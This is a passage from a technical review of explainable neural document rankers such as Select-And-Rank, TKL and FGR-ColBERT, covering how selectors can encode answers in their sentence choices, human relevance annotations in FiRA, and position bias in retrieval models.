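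The planted-sentence experiment comes closer to a direct test, because the researchers knew the real reason for the ranking. With "THIS IS A BUG" in every relevant document, a relevant page came first for every query. Mean average precision, which also reflects how many of the relevant documents the system finds, rose from 0.269 for the normal linear model to 0.39. nDCG@20 rose only from 0.597 to 0.66, probably because the sentence doesn't distinguish an excellent page from a passable one and a reranker can't recover pages that the first search missed. Since the selector almost always put the planted sentence first, anyone who read a few explanations would have found the fault.

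This is good evidence that Select-And-Rank can expose a blatant shortcut, but a planted sentence is an easy case because it contains the whole signal, always uses the same words, and predicts relevance perfectly. A real bias might be a preference for a writing style or for long lists, which would leave traces in every sentence and give Select-And-Rank no single one to put first. The experiment also didn't compare Select-And-Rank with another method. Deleting sentences one at a time from an ordinary BERT ranker's input would probably have revealed the planted sentence too.

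### A relevant article at rank 23

Leonhardt and colleagues also give an example of a failure that the selected sentences help to diagnose. It comes from FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose queries are claims and whose relevant documents contain evidence for or against them. The query was the false claim that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral. Two articles contain the evidence, and the linear selector chose five sentences from each.

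In the article on commodores, the selector's second choice was a sentence that places the rank below rear admiral. The ranker put this article third. In the article on rear admirals, the sentence that places the rank above commodore came 13th in the selector's order, so the ranker never received it. The researchers say this article ranked lower, at 23rd, because the selector missed its only relevant sentence.

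This diagnosis is plausible, but they did not test it. The selector's first choice from the same article was a sentence saying that the German equivalent of a rear admiral is superior to the rank other navies call commodore, so the ranker did have a sentence that contradicts the claim. Adding the missing sentence to the input and rescoring the article would show whether its absence made the difference.

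The selection does reveal another problem. Two of the five sentences are fragments ending in "(lit." and "(e.g.", evidently because the software mistook the full stops in these abbreviations for the ends of sentences. With only five places available, these fragments may have kept out something useful. An engineer could spot this at a glance and fix it, but could not have found it from the score alone.

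### Whether a score can be "unambiguously attributed" to the selection

Leonhardt and colleagues write that the ranker's decision can be "unambiguously attributed" to the extracted sentences. This is true in the sense that the ranker received no other text from the document. With the linear selector, the unselected text could affect the score only by competing for a place in the selection.

But the same argument would make ordinary truncated BERT interpretable, since its score comes entirely from the first 512 tokens. Nobody regards those tokens as an explanation. Twenty selected sentences are more interesting than the start of the page, but they contain about as much text, so a person who wants to know why the page scored 0.8 still has to read a full BERT input.

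Choosing fewer sentences would narrow this down, but it can lower ranking quality. On several collections of shorter documents, the researchers reduced k step by step to a single sentence. Ranking quality held up at first and then fell, at a point that depended on document length. They present this as a trade-off that users of the system can control. A guarantee about three sentences is much more useful than one about twenty, but their main results for long web pages concern twenty sentences.

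The researchers concede that the ranker may also rely on only some of the selected sentences. For the yoga query, they show only the highest-weighted sentence from each page, and infer from one about a hunting bow that the ranker confused two kinds of bow. It may well have done so, but the weight only shows which sentence the selector rated highest, and the ranker could have based its score on the other sentences it had from that page, of which there were up to 19.

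The guarantee can also fail when the selected sentences exceed BERT's input limit, because the software cuts off the end. With 20 sentences, some selections must exceed the limit, since half of all sentences have 25 tokens or more and the query takes up space too. The sentences stay in document order, so the last ones are cut whatever their weights. The sentence with the highest weight could therefore appear at the top of the explanation without having reached the ranker. Dropping the lowest-weighted sentences until the rest fit would fix this.

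Part of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. In their slides on the model, Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand give the usual definition, but then ask how well the selected sentences represent their document. Their user study tests this instead, by checking whether people can judge a page's relevance from the selection. A selection could summarize the page very well and still consist mostly of sentences the ranker didn't use.

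Joint training also creates a risk that the selector learns to encode the answer in its choice of sentences, and the ranker learns to read the answer from that choice itself. Staged training largely avoids this risk.

### Several selections that work equally well

Select-And-Rank and truncated BERT rank about equally well, but they don't process the same text. In more than 90% of the query-document pairs from TREC-DL, at least part of the selected text lay beyond the point where truncated BERT cuts off the document. Leonhardt and colleagues infer that web pages repeat their relevant information, so several different selections would give similar performance.

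If they are right, the explanation "this page ranks high because of these sentences" can correctly identify the text behind the score and still mislead, because the page might rank about as high without those sentences. Suppose the selector picks only sentence 2 from the bean page, so the score depends on that sentence alone. If the page's owner deleted it, the selector would pick sentence 4 instead and the score would barely change.

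The evidence that selections are interchangeable is indirect, because the two rankers, like the versions of EviRerank, were trained on different inputs. A stricter test would give one trained ranker different selections from the same page and check whether the page's score stays the same.

### Using Select-And-Rank to explain ordinary BERT

Leonhardt and colleagues also propose using their model to explain truncated BERT. Since truncated BERT gets roughly the first 20 sentences, they restricted the selector to those and varied how many it could choose. Ranking quality levelled off at about 10 sentences and roughly matched that of truncated BERT. On TREC-DL, 10 selected sentences gave an nDCG@20 of 0.569, while cutting the input to its first 256 tokens, a similar amount of text, gave only 0.363.

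The experiment shows that about half of the opening text is enough to rank well if it is the right half. The comparison with 256 tokens probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing sentences. The truncated ranker scored 0.363, far below the 0.487 of the first search, so the shorter input may have hurt its performance in some way beyond the loss of evidence.

The larger problem is that the ranking comes from a different model from truncated BERT. Select-And-Rank has its own BERT, which learned from selected sentences. When it ranks well from 10 sentences, those sentences are enough for Select-And-Rank, but truncated BERT may not have relied on them.

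Two models can have equal nDCG and still rank documents differently. Let A and B be relevant pages and C and D irrelevant ones. One ranker returns A, C, B, D and another returns B, D, A, C. Both have relevant pages at ranks 1 and 3, so both get an nDCG of 0.92, but they order four of the six pairs differently. An explanation of why the second ranker put B first wouldn't help readers understand the first ranker, which put B third.

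Even complete agreement would not settle the matter, because two models can make similar predictions for the same input but give importance to different features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines this as the Rashomon effect. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) looked for it in the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one example, some models ranked a feature first of 20 in importance and others ranked it eleventh, although their accuracy was nearly identical. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) also found support for the effect and reported that the choice of metric matters when comparing explanations. These studies did not examine document rankers, but when a web page repeats itself, rankers can reach similar results from different text.

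Newer rankers differ in their choices too. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) gave three language models the same pools of evidence, which people had put together. GPT consistently picked more redundant items, while Llama tended towards more varied ones when it could select more. These differences would make it risky to use one of the models to explain another.

One could test the proposal directly by giving truncated BERT itself the 10 selected sentences and comparing its scores and document ranking with those from its normal input. If they barely changed, the sentences would be sufficient for BERT, whichever model had found them. A second model can be a good source of guesses about the first, as long as someone checks them on the first. The ranking results that Leonhardt and colleagues report do not include this check.

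### Later work

The final version of the Select-And-Rank paper appeared in 2023, but its ranker is the original 2018 BERT. There seems to be no published replication of the paper. Li and colleagues compare EviRerank with IDCM and several other systems that select blocks, but not with Select-And-Rank. Select-And-Rank's best nDCG@10 on TREC-DL 2019 was 0.646, about 0.10 below EviRerank's, although the two systems may not have reranked the same candidates.

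*Gumbel Reranking* (2025) applies the same training method, Gumbel noise with relaxed top-k sampling, to whole documents. Its reranker chooses documents for a language model that answers questions, and is trained on that model's loss. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, this improved the recall of indirectly relevant documents by 10.4%. Because the reranker selects whole documents, its selections don't explain why a document ranks where it does.

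The closest recent relative of Select-And-Rank is the model in *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025), which both reranks passages and marks their useful sentences. It was trained to shorten text before a language model answers from it. Llama 3 answered questions from a passage and cited the sentences it used, and those sentences served as training labels. The model, a cross-encoder, processes the query and the passage once and outputs a relevance score for the passage and a probability of keeping each token. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold, so it can keep anywhere from none to all of the sentences, whereas Select-And-Rank always takes k.

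However, Provence's selection is weaker as an explanation of the relevance score. Provence computes the score from the whole passage, and a term in the training loss keeps it close to the score of the reranker that the researchers started from. A separate output, trained on Llama's citations, selects the sentences, so a discarded sentence could have been decisive for the score. The selection does limit what the answering model receives, so it explains the answer better than the rank.

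*CURATOR* (2026) likewise selects short pieces of evidence for a language model to answer from. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it achieved 64.8% higher evidence recall than Qwen3-Reranker, a specialised ranking model, when both selected short spans. Evidence recall measures whether the system found the right evidence, not whether that evidence accounts for any ranking score.

The input limit that made selection necessary has largely gone, and there is now less support for truncating documents. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports that processing whole documents instead of their first 512 tokens helped every strong system on Robust04, a news collection. On long German documents cut to 1,024 tokens, every reranker did worse than a good first search alone. With 8,192 tokens, 23 of 31 systems significantly improved on one of the strong first searches. Select-And-Rank and truncated BERT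 may therefore have scored similarly because of the BERT-era models and the collections in that experiment. Elsewhere, the start of a document may be a poor substitute for selected sentences.

Selection can still help when several documents have to share the input, as Li and colleagues found with RankZephyr. With 300 tokens per document, nDCG@10 on TREC-DL 2019 was 0.677 using the start of each document, 0.726 using selected blocks, and 0.639 using random blocks. With 600 tokens per document, selection made almost no difference (0.635 and 0.631).

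According to *XProvence* (2026), a multilingual successor to Provence, people who build search systems still often prefer older BERT-style cross-encoders, which are efficient and easy to deploy, to large language models. Select-And-Rank remains a practical design for systems that use these cross-encoders, especially with a small k and a check that every selected sentence fits into the ranker's input.

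## How a selector can pass on the answer through its choice

Most research on whether a jointly trained selector encodes the answer in its choice is about text classifiers, which used the same two-part design years before Select-And-Rank did.

### One cost for two networks

Select-then-predict classifiers began with *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). The main task was to predict how reviewers had rated a beer's look, smell and palate. A selector gives each word of the review a value z of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and a predictor estimates the rating y from the kept words alone. Both networks learn by minimizing the same cost:

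cost = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises each kept word, and the third penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these penalties.

The selections were often sensible. For the beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. The figure for an attention model was 80.6%. Neither model was trained on marked sentences.

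However, the training objective favors any short selection from which the predictor can recover the rating, whether or not the selection is sensible. The selector also processes the whole review, in both directions, before it keeps or drops a word, so it can infer the rating first and then choose words to match.

### A code made of harmless sentences

An invented example uses the query about storing cooked beans and 1,000 pages, half of them relevant. Every page has a sentence about containers and a sentence about cooking in bulk, and neither helps to tell the relevant pages from the others. The selector processes the whole page and judges its relevance correctly 90% of the time. It passes on the sentence about containers if it judges the page relevant, and the one about cooking in bulk if it doesn't.

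| | Predictor gets "containers" | Predictor gets "cooking in bulk" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 relevant pages | 450 | 50 |
| 500 irrelevant pages | 50 | 450 |

The predictor learns to output 0.9 for containers and 0.1 for cooking in bulk. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

An honest selector could lead to the same accuracy, but it might need two sentences, one to establish that the page is about cooked beans and one to give the number of days. If each sentence adds 0.02 to the loss and we ignore the third term, the loss is 0.13 for the honest selection and 0.11 for the code, so training favours the code.

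The predictor's output depends only on the selected sentence, but what that sentence says about containers is not the reason for the score. If the page's owner deleted the sentence giving the number of days, the selector would switch to the sentence about cooking in bulk and the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, even though the predictor never received the deleted sentence.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this kind of encoding through conditional dependence. In the example, knowing that a page contains the sentence about containers leaves the chance of relevance at 50%. Knowing that the selector chose that sentence raises the chance to 90%, so the choice adds information that the words don't contain.

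### Codes in trained classifiers

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure "degeneration" in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In one experiment, they gave the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text, which made it easy to learn a code for passing that label to the predictor. On short beer reviews, the predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight words, while a classifier with the full text reached 87.1%.

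They also trained a separate classifier on the words the selector had left out, and it reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% for the words left out by a random selection. Removing the selector's words therefore did less harm than removing random ones. Either the selector had chosen unusually uninformative words, or the separate classifier could tell the label from where the gaps were, and both explanations would point to a code.

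Their remedy, complement control, adds a third network that predicts the label from the left-out words. Training penalizes the selector unless this network does worse than the predictor by a set margin. Accuracy from the left-out words fell to 73.6%, while the predictor's accuracy fell only to 85.3%.

Complement control makes the selector pass on the evidence, but the predictor does not have to use it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the selector passes on all the evidence and adds the first word of the text for one label or the first two words for the other. The predictor can then rely on this cue alone. The left-out words contain no evidence, so the penalty disappears, and the selection looks more convincing than before.

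Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training can favour selections that encode the label. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and each selected feature adds a penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature, however many really determine the label.

They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits with L2X, an existing method that trains its selector and predictor together. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly when it could keep only one of the 784 pixels. One pixel is not enough to show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but the selector can use the pixel's position to pass its answer to the predictor.

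To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel kept or dropped at random, so it could not learn the selector's code. Given only the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X got 11.4% right, close to chance for ten digits. This is weaker evidence of a code than it seems, because EVAL-X was trained on images with about half their pixels and would have performed poorly on any single pixel.

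A comparison between two of their own methods, BASE-X and REAL-X, is more convincing. The methods shared most of their design, but BASE-X trained its selector and predictor together, while REAL-X trained its predictor only on random selections. When the evaluator replaced each method's own predictor, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 56.9% for BASE-X and from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X.

A milder kind of leak leaves out only part of the reason. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café where the temperature determines which drinks matter for profit. If the selector picks iced tea sales, the predictor can infer that the day was warm, so the selector can leave out the temperature. In artificial data where one such feature always mattered, the jointly trained INVASE selected it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. REAL-X always selected it. Hide&Seek, which trains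 both parts together but replaces unselected values with random ones from the data instead of zeros, also reached a median of 100%.

This leak is probably a more realistic risk for search than the code about containers. Suppose a page has the sentence "It keeps for three to four days", and only the heading shows whether "it" means beans or soup. A selector could pass the sentence to the ranker only when the heading is about beans, and the ranker could learn to score it highly. The sentence would be part of the reason for the score, but the explanation would leave out the heading.

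### How a code can start by accident

In the examples so far, the selector can judge the label well. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a code can also develop from a chance imbalance in the selector's early choices, even when the dataset has no misleading patterns. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a positive sign, which rewards the selector for picking more of them from those reviews. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes a similar problem, which earlier researchers called "interlocking", where the predictor adapts to poor selections and its success then reinforces them.

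Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized accidental patterns in the training data. This is a different problem from a selector that encodes the answer in its choice, because that code works on new documents too.

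They then trained an attacker to find text in each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker often succeeded against an ordinary select-then-predict classifier. To counter this, they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, which reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%. Some of the successful attacks may have used real evidence, though, since a positive review can contain a complaint.

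On beer reviews, the words selected with the remedy agreed better with those people had marked than the ordinary classifier's did, in all nine comparisons. On hotel reviews about service, agreement rose from 33.5 to 47.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. So a classifier can be almost always right even when people would reject its selections. But better agreement doesn't prove that the predictor stopped using a code.

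### Why people misread the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain the problem through what people assume about highlighted text. Some assume it is a summary the system made before reaching a decision, and others assume it is evidence the system collected afterwards to support one. A select-then-predict system guarantees neither. The selector may already have made a hidden decision, in which case the text isn't a neutral summary. The text also isn't evidence for a finished decision, because the predictor decides after the selection.

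Jacovi and Goldberg call a selection a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in ways people would not expect, such as through position or punctuation. To see whether this is possible in practice, they tried to predict classifiers' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For film reviews, the predictions were right 69% of the time with the method of Lei and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. With FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, they were right 54% of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

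A selection can also mislead when the selected words are reasonable. In their example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the predictor. A person would see an understandable mistake and have no reason to suspect a bias against Iran. An engineer would look for the fault in the predictor, although it is in the selector.

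People also find it hard to learn how a selector works from examples. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with words of similar meaning. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 34% of cases for one classifier and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. This shows that the selectors were hard to understand, but not that they encoded the answer in their choices.

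Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for a short extract that leads the same predictor to the same decision. The extract cannot have caused the decision, so it can only serve as supporting evidence, and it may leave out other evidence. Rerankers that accept whole documents could work this way, but they would lose the computational savings of selecting first.

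### Which rankers are exposed

These demonstrations used classifiers, so their implications for document rankers are inferences. A selector can usefully pass on the answer through its choice only if it can judge the whole document and the scoring model has learned from that selector's choices.

| Ranker | How it selects text | Did the scorer learn from the selections? | Room for a code |
|---|---|---|---|
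| BERT-3S | Scores each sentence separately | No | None |
| IDCM | Scores each passage separately | No | Very little |
| EviRerank | Scores blocks separately, then adds a summary based on all of them | Yes, but the selector did not learn from the scorer | Little |
| Select-And-Rank, linear selector | Scores each sentence separately | Yes, in joint training | Little |
| Select-And-Rank, LSTM selector | Processes the whole document first | Yes, in joint training | Most |

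With Select-And-Rank's linear selector, deleting an unselected sentence changes neither the selection nor the score. An unselected sentence therefore cannot switch the selection from containers to cooking in bulk, as one did in the invented example. But the selection still shows that the selector rated no other sentence on the page higher, so the ranker may learn to give a page a low score when its best sentence is a weak match.

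The LSTM selector has no such protection, because an unselected sentence can change the weights of all the others. Select-And-Rank's sampling method doesn't prevent codes either, since L2X uses a closely related method. Select-And-Rank's ranker gets the sentences joined without gaps, so a code based on position would be hard to use. But web pages contain plenty of harmless sentences that could serve as a code instead, such as copyright notices and invitations to subscribe.

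Selectors also probably do little encoding in practice. A selection of 20 sentences usually has room for the real evidence, so encoding the answer helps less than it would with one sentence. Leonhardt and colleagues suggest using simple selectors because they are fast, and their lower risk of encoding is another reason to prefer them.

EviRerank shows that a scorer can use a signal that the selector was not trained to provide. Pages with few high-scoring blocks give the language model a shorter input, and the model may have learned during fine-tuning to use that length as a clue.

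The risk could grow if a large language model processes the whole page and picks the passages, since it can judge relevance well on its own. Puli and colleagues found encoding in explanations generated by language models. Keeping the scorer fixed while the selector learns would prevent the two from learning a shared code. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) does this for a classifier of microscope slides, running each selection through the same unchanged classifier.

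### How to test a ranker for a code

The bean example suggests a test in which unselected sentences are deleted from high-scoring pages and the selector and ranker are run again. If the selector replaces one harmless sentence with another and the score falls, the unselected text was affecting the score through the selector's choice. The linear selector would pass automatically, so this test is mainly for selectors that process the whole document.

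A second test adapts EVAL-X. It trains another cross-encoder on random selections of 20 sentences, then has it rank documents from the sentences that the selector picked. If the original ranker does well with these sentences and the new one does much worse, the original may be using a code. Both should also rank from random selections, to check that the new ranker isn't simply weaker. The new ranker shouldn't train on the selector's own choices because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, it could learn the code too. A version that takes less work would give the jointly selected sentences to truncated BERT, which never trained with the selector.

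A selector could pass the second test and still encode the answer in its choice of sentences. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selections that encode a classifier's decision and still score well on EVAL-X. One method picks words that generally go with the predicted label, whether or not the classifier used them. A search selector could do the same by judging a page from one part and then passing on other sentences that match the query. The deletion test would be more likely to detect this.

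It is unclear whether anyone has run either test on a document ranker, but Yu and colleagues compared selected and left-out words on the task of retrieving similar questions from the AskUbuntu forum. The full text gave a mean average precision of 51.6 out of 100. With the method of Lei and colleagues, the selected 20% of the words gave 43.6 and the left-out words gave 47.8. With complement control, the scores were 48.6 and 46.1. The original selector had clearly missed useful evidence. This is a sign of poor selection rather than a hidden verdict, because the selected words would have scored high if the selector had successfully encoded the verdict in its choice.

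## Comparing what a ranker used with what people marked: TKL, FiRA and FGR-ColBERT

Even if a selection contains no hidden codes, it can consist of sentences that nobody would give as a reason. To test whether a ranker relies on the text people consider relevant, researchers need documents in which people have marked that text. TREC-DL's assessors graded only whole documents, so a group at TU Wien collected these marks in 2020.

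### FiRA: the relevant words in 1,990 documents

Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020) built the FiRA dataset, described in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*. They took the 43 test queries of TREC-DL 2019 and the 1,990 documents that assessors had given one of the two highest grades. They split each document into snippets of whole sentences, each at most 130 words long, which is about what fits on a phone screen. They used at most 30 snippets per document, so nobody judged the ends of the longest documents.

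As a course exercise, 87 computer science students judged the roughly 24,200 snippets. They saw one snippet at a time, in random order, so that text near the end of a document got as much attention as text near the start. At least three students judged each snippet, for 78,340 judgements in all. The researchers used the majority label, or the highest label in a tie. Students who chose one of the top two labels also had to select the relevant words.

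| Label | Meaning | Share of snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Nothing to do with the query | 56% |
| Topic | On the general subject, but no answer | 26% |
| Partial | Part of an answer | 13% |
| Perfect | A full and direct answer | 5% |

Only 18% of the snippets contained even part of an answer, or a little over two of the twelve in an average document, although all came from documents that experts had graded highly. Most of the text in a relevant document therefore doesn't help answer the query, which supports the idea of ranking documents from a few sentences.

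The true share may be somewhat higher, because a snippet can lose the context that makes it an answer, such as the heading above it. The students selected fewer words from the first and last sentences of snippets. This was still true when the researchers swapped the two halves of a snippet, as they did in half of the cases, so that different sentences came first and last. The researchers suspect that missing context was the cause.

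### How far the students agreed

Every student also judged the same ten snippets. The researchers compared each student with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was between 0.5 and 0.8 for whether a snippet was relevant, and in the same range for the selected words. With all four labels, it fell to between 0.3 and 0.6. These figures probably overstate the dataset's reliability, because they measure agreement with the majority of 87 people, which is steadier than any one person's judgment. Two students would probably agree less with each other, and most of FiRA's labels each come from about three students.

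One of the ten snippets describes spruce trees, for a query about what they look like. Forty-four students called it Perfect, 31 Partial, 1 Topic and 3 Wrong. If we drew three of these students at random and applied FiRA's voting rule, the label would almost always be Perfect or Partial, and it would be Perfect about 65% of the time. Both labels are defensible, because the snippet is a full answer for someone who wants a short description and a partial one for someone who wants an exhaustive account.

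FiRA is therefore a fairly good standard for judging whether a snippet is relevant, but a poor one for judging how relevant it is. Even a careful person would not mark exactly the same words as FiRA's annotators, so a system shouldn't be expected to.

### Asking assessors for their reason

How researchers ask also affects which text people mark. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) had workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge 700 web pages, with five workers for each page. In one version of the task, workers only chose a label. In another, they also pasted two or three sentences from the page to justify it.

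Giving a reason improved the judgements. Agreement on whether a page was relevant rose from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79, and a single worker matched TREC's grades 80% of the time instead of 65%. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per page with the excerpt and 27 without it. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people already form a reason when they judge a page, and that the task only makes them write it down. The extra step may also have discouraged careless clicking, as they had hoped.

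Accurate workers tended to paste similar text. When the researchers kept only judgements whose excerpts overlapped with someone else's, the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 92% to 96%. However, the researchers expected workers to stop at one of the first plausible excerpts, so a shared excerpt isn't necessarily the only good one on the page. On the page about storing beans, sentences 2 and 4 both answer the query. A worker would probably paste sentence 2, and a ranker that relied on sentence 4 would then be counted as disagreeing. FiRA's students, who marked relevant words in every snippet, would have marked both.

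Some reasons for a judgement are not in the page's text. In about 10% of cases, workers reported that nothing in the text supported their judgement. The researchers had provided this option for pages such as those made up mostly of images. For a query about adopting a dog, the first worker pasted a sentence inviting visitors to view a charity's rescue dogs. A second worker lowered the grade because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably in the US, a reason that no selection of sentences about dogs would have conveyed.

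### TKL: a score from three short regions

The ranker that the FiRA researchers examined was TKL, which Hofstätter, Zamani and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Local Self-Attention over Long Text for Efficient Document Retrieval*. It handles up to 4,000 words of a document and computes the score from three small parts of it:

1. A small neural network turns each word into a vector. It processes the document in windows of 40 words, with 10 more on either side for context, and processes the query separately.
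2. TKL compares every query word with every document word and sorts the similarities into 11 overlapping bands, from −1 to 1. A similarity c counts towards the band centred on μ with a value of exp(−(c − μ)² / (2 × 0.1²)). A similarity of 0.8 therefore counts as 1 in the band at 0.8 and as 0.14 in the bands at 0.6 and 1.
3. A region of 30 words slides along the document. For each query word and band, TKL adds up the values inside the region and passes the total x through the function a·x^(1/b) − c, where this c is a constant. The function flattens as x grows, so a tenth match adds less than the first. TKL learns how a, b and c should depend on the query word.
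4. Adding up the query words and weighting the bands gives one value for the region. The values along the document form a curve whose peaks are the places that match the query best.
5. TKL takes the three highest peaks, at least one region apart, and the values next to them. Their weighted sum is the document's score.

On TREC-DL 2019, TKL scored an nDCG@10 of 0.644. Its predecessor, which used only the first 200 words, scored 0.594, and BERT with the same 200 words scored 0.642. TKL was about nine times as fast as BERT. On the larger set of MS MARCO queries, BERT scored higher, with 0.417 against TKL's 0.396.

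TKL outputs the positions of the three regions along with the score, so a search page could highlight them. Unlike attention weights, the regions are part of the calculation that produces the score. They don't quite contain everything that affects the score, because a word's vector also depends on the other words in its window, some up to about 50 words away.

### TKL's regions and the students' marks

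Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues compared the regions TKL used with the students' marks in FiRA. For each position in the relevant documents, they counted the words that both had chosen, those that only TKL had used, and those that only the students had marked. TKL rarely selected regions beyond the beginning of a document, although the students had marked plenty of text further down. The researchers call the missed words an "iceberg".

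The original paper on TKL reports more favourable results. The best region began after the 500th word in 24.5% of cases, the second-best in 41.5% and the third-best in 46.4%, and the paper concluded that TKL finds relevant text in every part of a document. The two results are compatible because TKL does use later text, but less than one would expect from where the relevant text is. The median document in FiRA has 1,171 words, so more than half of it comes after the 500th. Relevant text in FiRA is more common near the start, but the skew is not very strong.

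The words that TKL used and no student marked are a more serious concern than the marked words it missed, because they may have raised a page's score without making it more relevant. In a relevant snippet, a student selected 43 words on average, or roughly 95 words for an average document. TKL's three regions hold 90 words, so it has to miss some relevant text in any document with much more of it than average. The missed text may not be necessary to rank a page high if the three regions already show that the page answers the query.

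TKL probably favors the beginning partly because of its training data. The limit of three regions doesn't explain this preference. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that relevant text in MS MARCO is concentrated near the start and that models trained on it pick up and amplify this bias. Web pages also tend to open with titles and introductions that repeat the words of a likely query. TKL relies on word matches, so it may score such an opening highly even if the answer comes later.

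Suppose TKL's best region on the bean page is an introduction that mentions cooked beans and fridges but gives no number of days, while students mark the sentence with the number. The two don't overlap at all, but highlighting the introduction is still the right explanation, because TKL computed its score from it. The disagreement shows that the ranker relied on text that doesn't answer the query, which is something an explanation should reveal.

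This reasoning works only because we know how TKL's regions enter the score. With a post-hoc explanation, low agreement could mean that the ranker relied on odd text or that the explanation was wrong about which text the ranker relied on. The same ambiguity arises when researchers score deletion-based explanations against relevant passages.

FiRA also contains only relevant documents, so it can't show what TKL relied on when it ranked an irrelevant page near the top.

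### Position bias in newer models

TKL dates from 2020, and more recent rerankers seem to have largely overcome this bias. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested whether models find a passage less easily when the answer comes late in it. The passages had 500 to 1,024 words, and a language model wrote questions about the beginning, middle or end of each. These are the nDCG@10 results for four of the models:

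| Model | Answer at the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| text-embedding-3-large (one vector per passage) | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| ColBERTv2 (one vector per token) | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.643 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (cross-encoder) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

The paper credits the cross-encoders' steady results to the way they process the query and passage together, whereas TKL, like ColBERT, turns each into vectors separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because another ColBERT-style model fell only from 0.921 to 0.867. The passages were also shorter than many web pages, and the results show only that cross-encoders can find late answers, not which words they used to find them.

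The bias remains common in embedding models, which represent each document by a vector and often carry out the first search. Zeng and colleagues tested ten of these models in ten languages, comparing only documents of similar length because long documents are harder to find wherever the answer is. Most models favoured text near the beginning, at least one favoured the end, and the bias grew with document length. If the first search misses a page because its answer is near the bottom, the reranker never scores that page, so explanations of the reranker's scores would not show what went wrong.

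### FGR-ColBERT: highlights trained on a language model's labels

TKL highlights the text its score came from, whether or not people would mark the same text. FGR-ColBERT (Jarolím and Fajčík, 2026) instead learns to highlight what people would mark.

It extends ColBERT, which stores a vector for every token of every passage in advance. At search time, ColBERT finds the best-matching passage token for each query token and adds up the similarities:

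score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of query token i and passage token j. FGR-ColBERT keeps this formula for ranking. For the highlights, it first passes all the vectors through a small extra network, giving q̂ᵢ and d̂ⱼ. It then finds the best-matching query token for each passage token and turns the similarity into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

pⱼ = σ(maxᵢ (q̂ᵢ · d̂ⱼ))

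The system highlights the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold.

Training FGR-ColBERT to highlight relevant text requires labels for individual tokens, which are expensive to collect from people. Jarolím and Fajčík instead had Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, mark the relevant text in MS MARCO passages. The training loss has one part for ranking passages as a cross-encoder does and another for highlighting the tokens that Gemma marked.

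To test the result, three people marked the relevant text in 140 pairs of queries and passages. The measure was token F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that people had marked (precision) with the share of marked tokens that the system highlighted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

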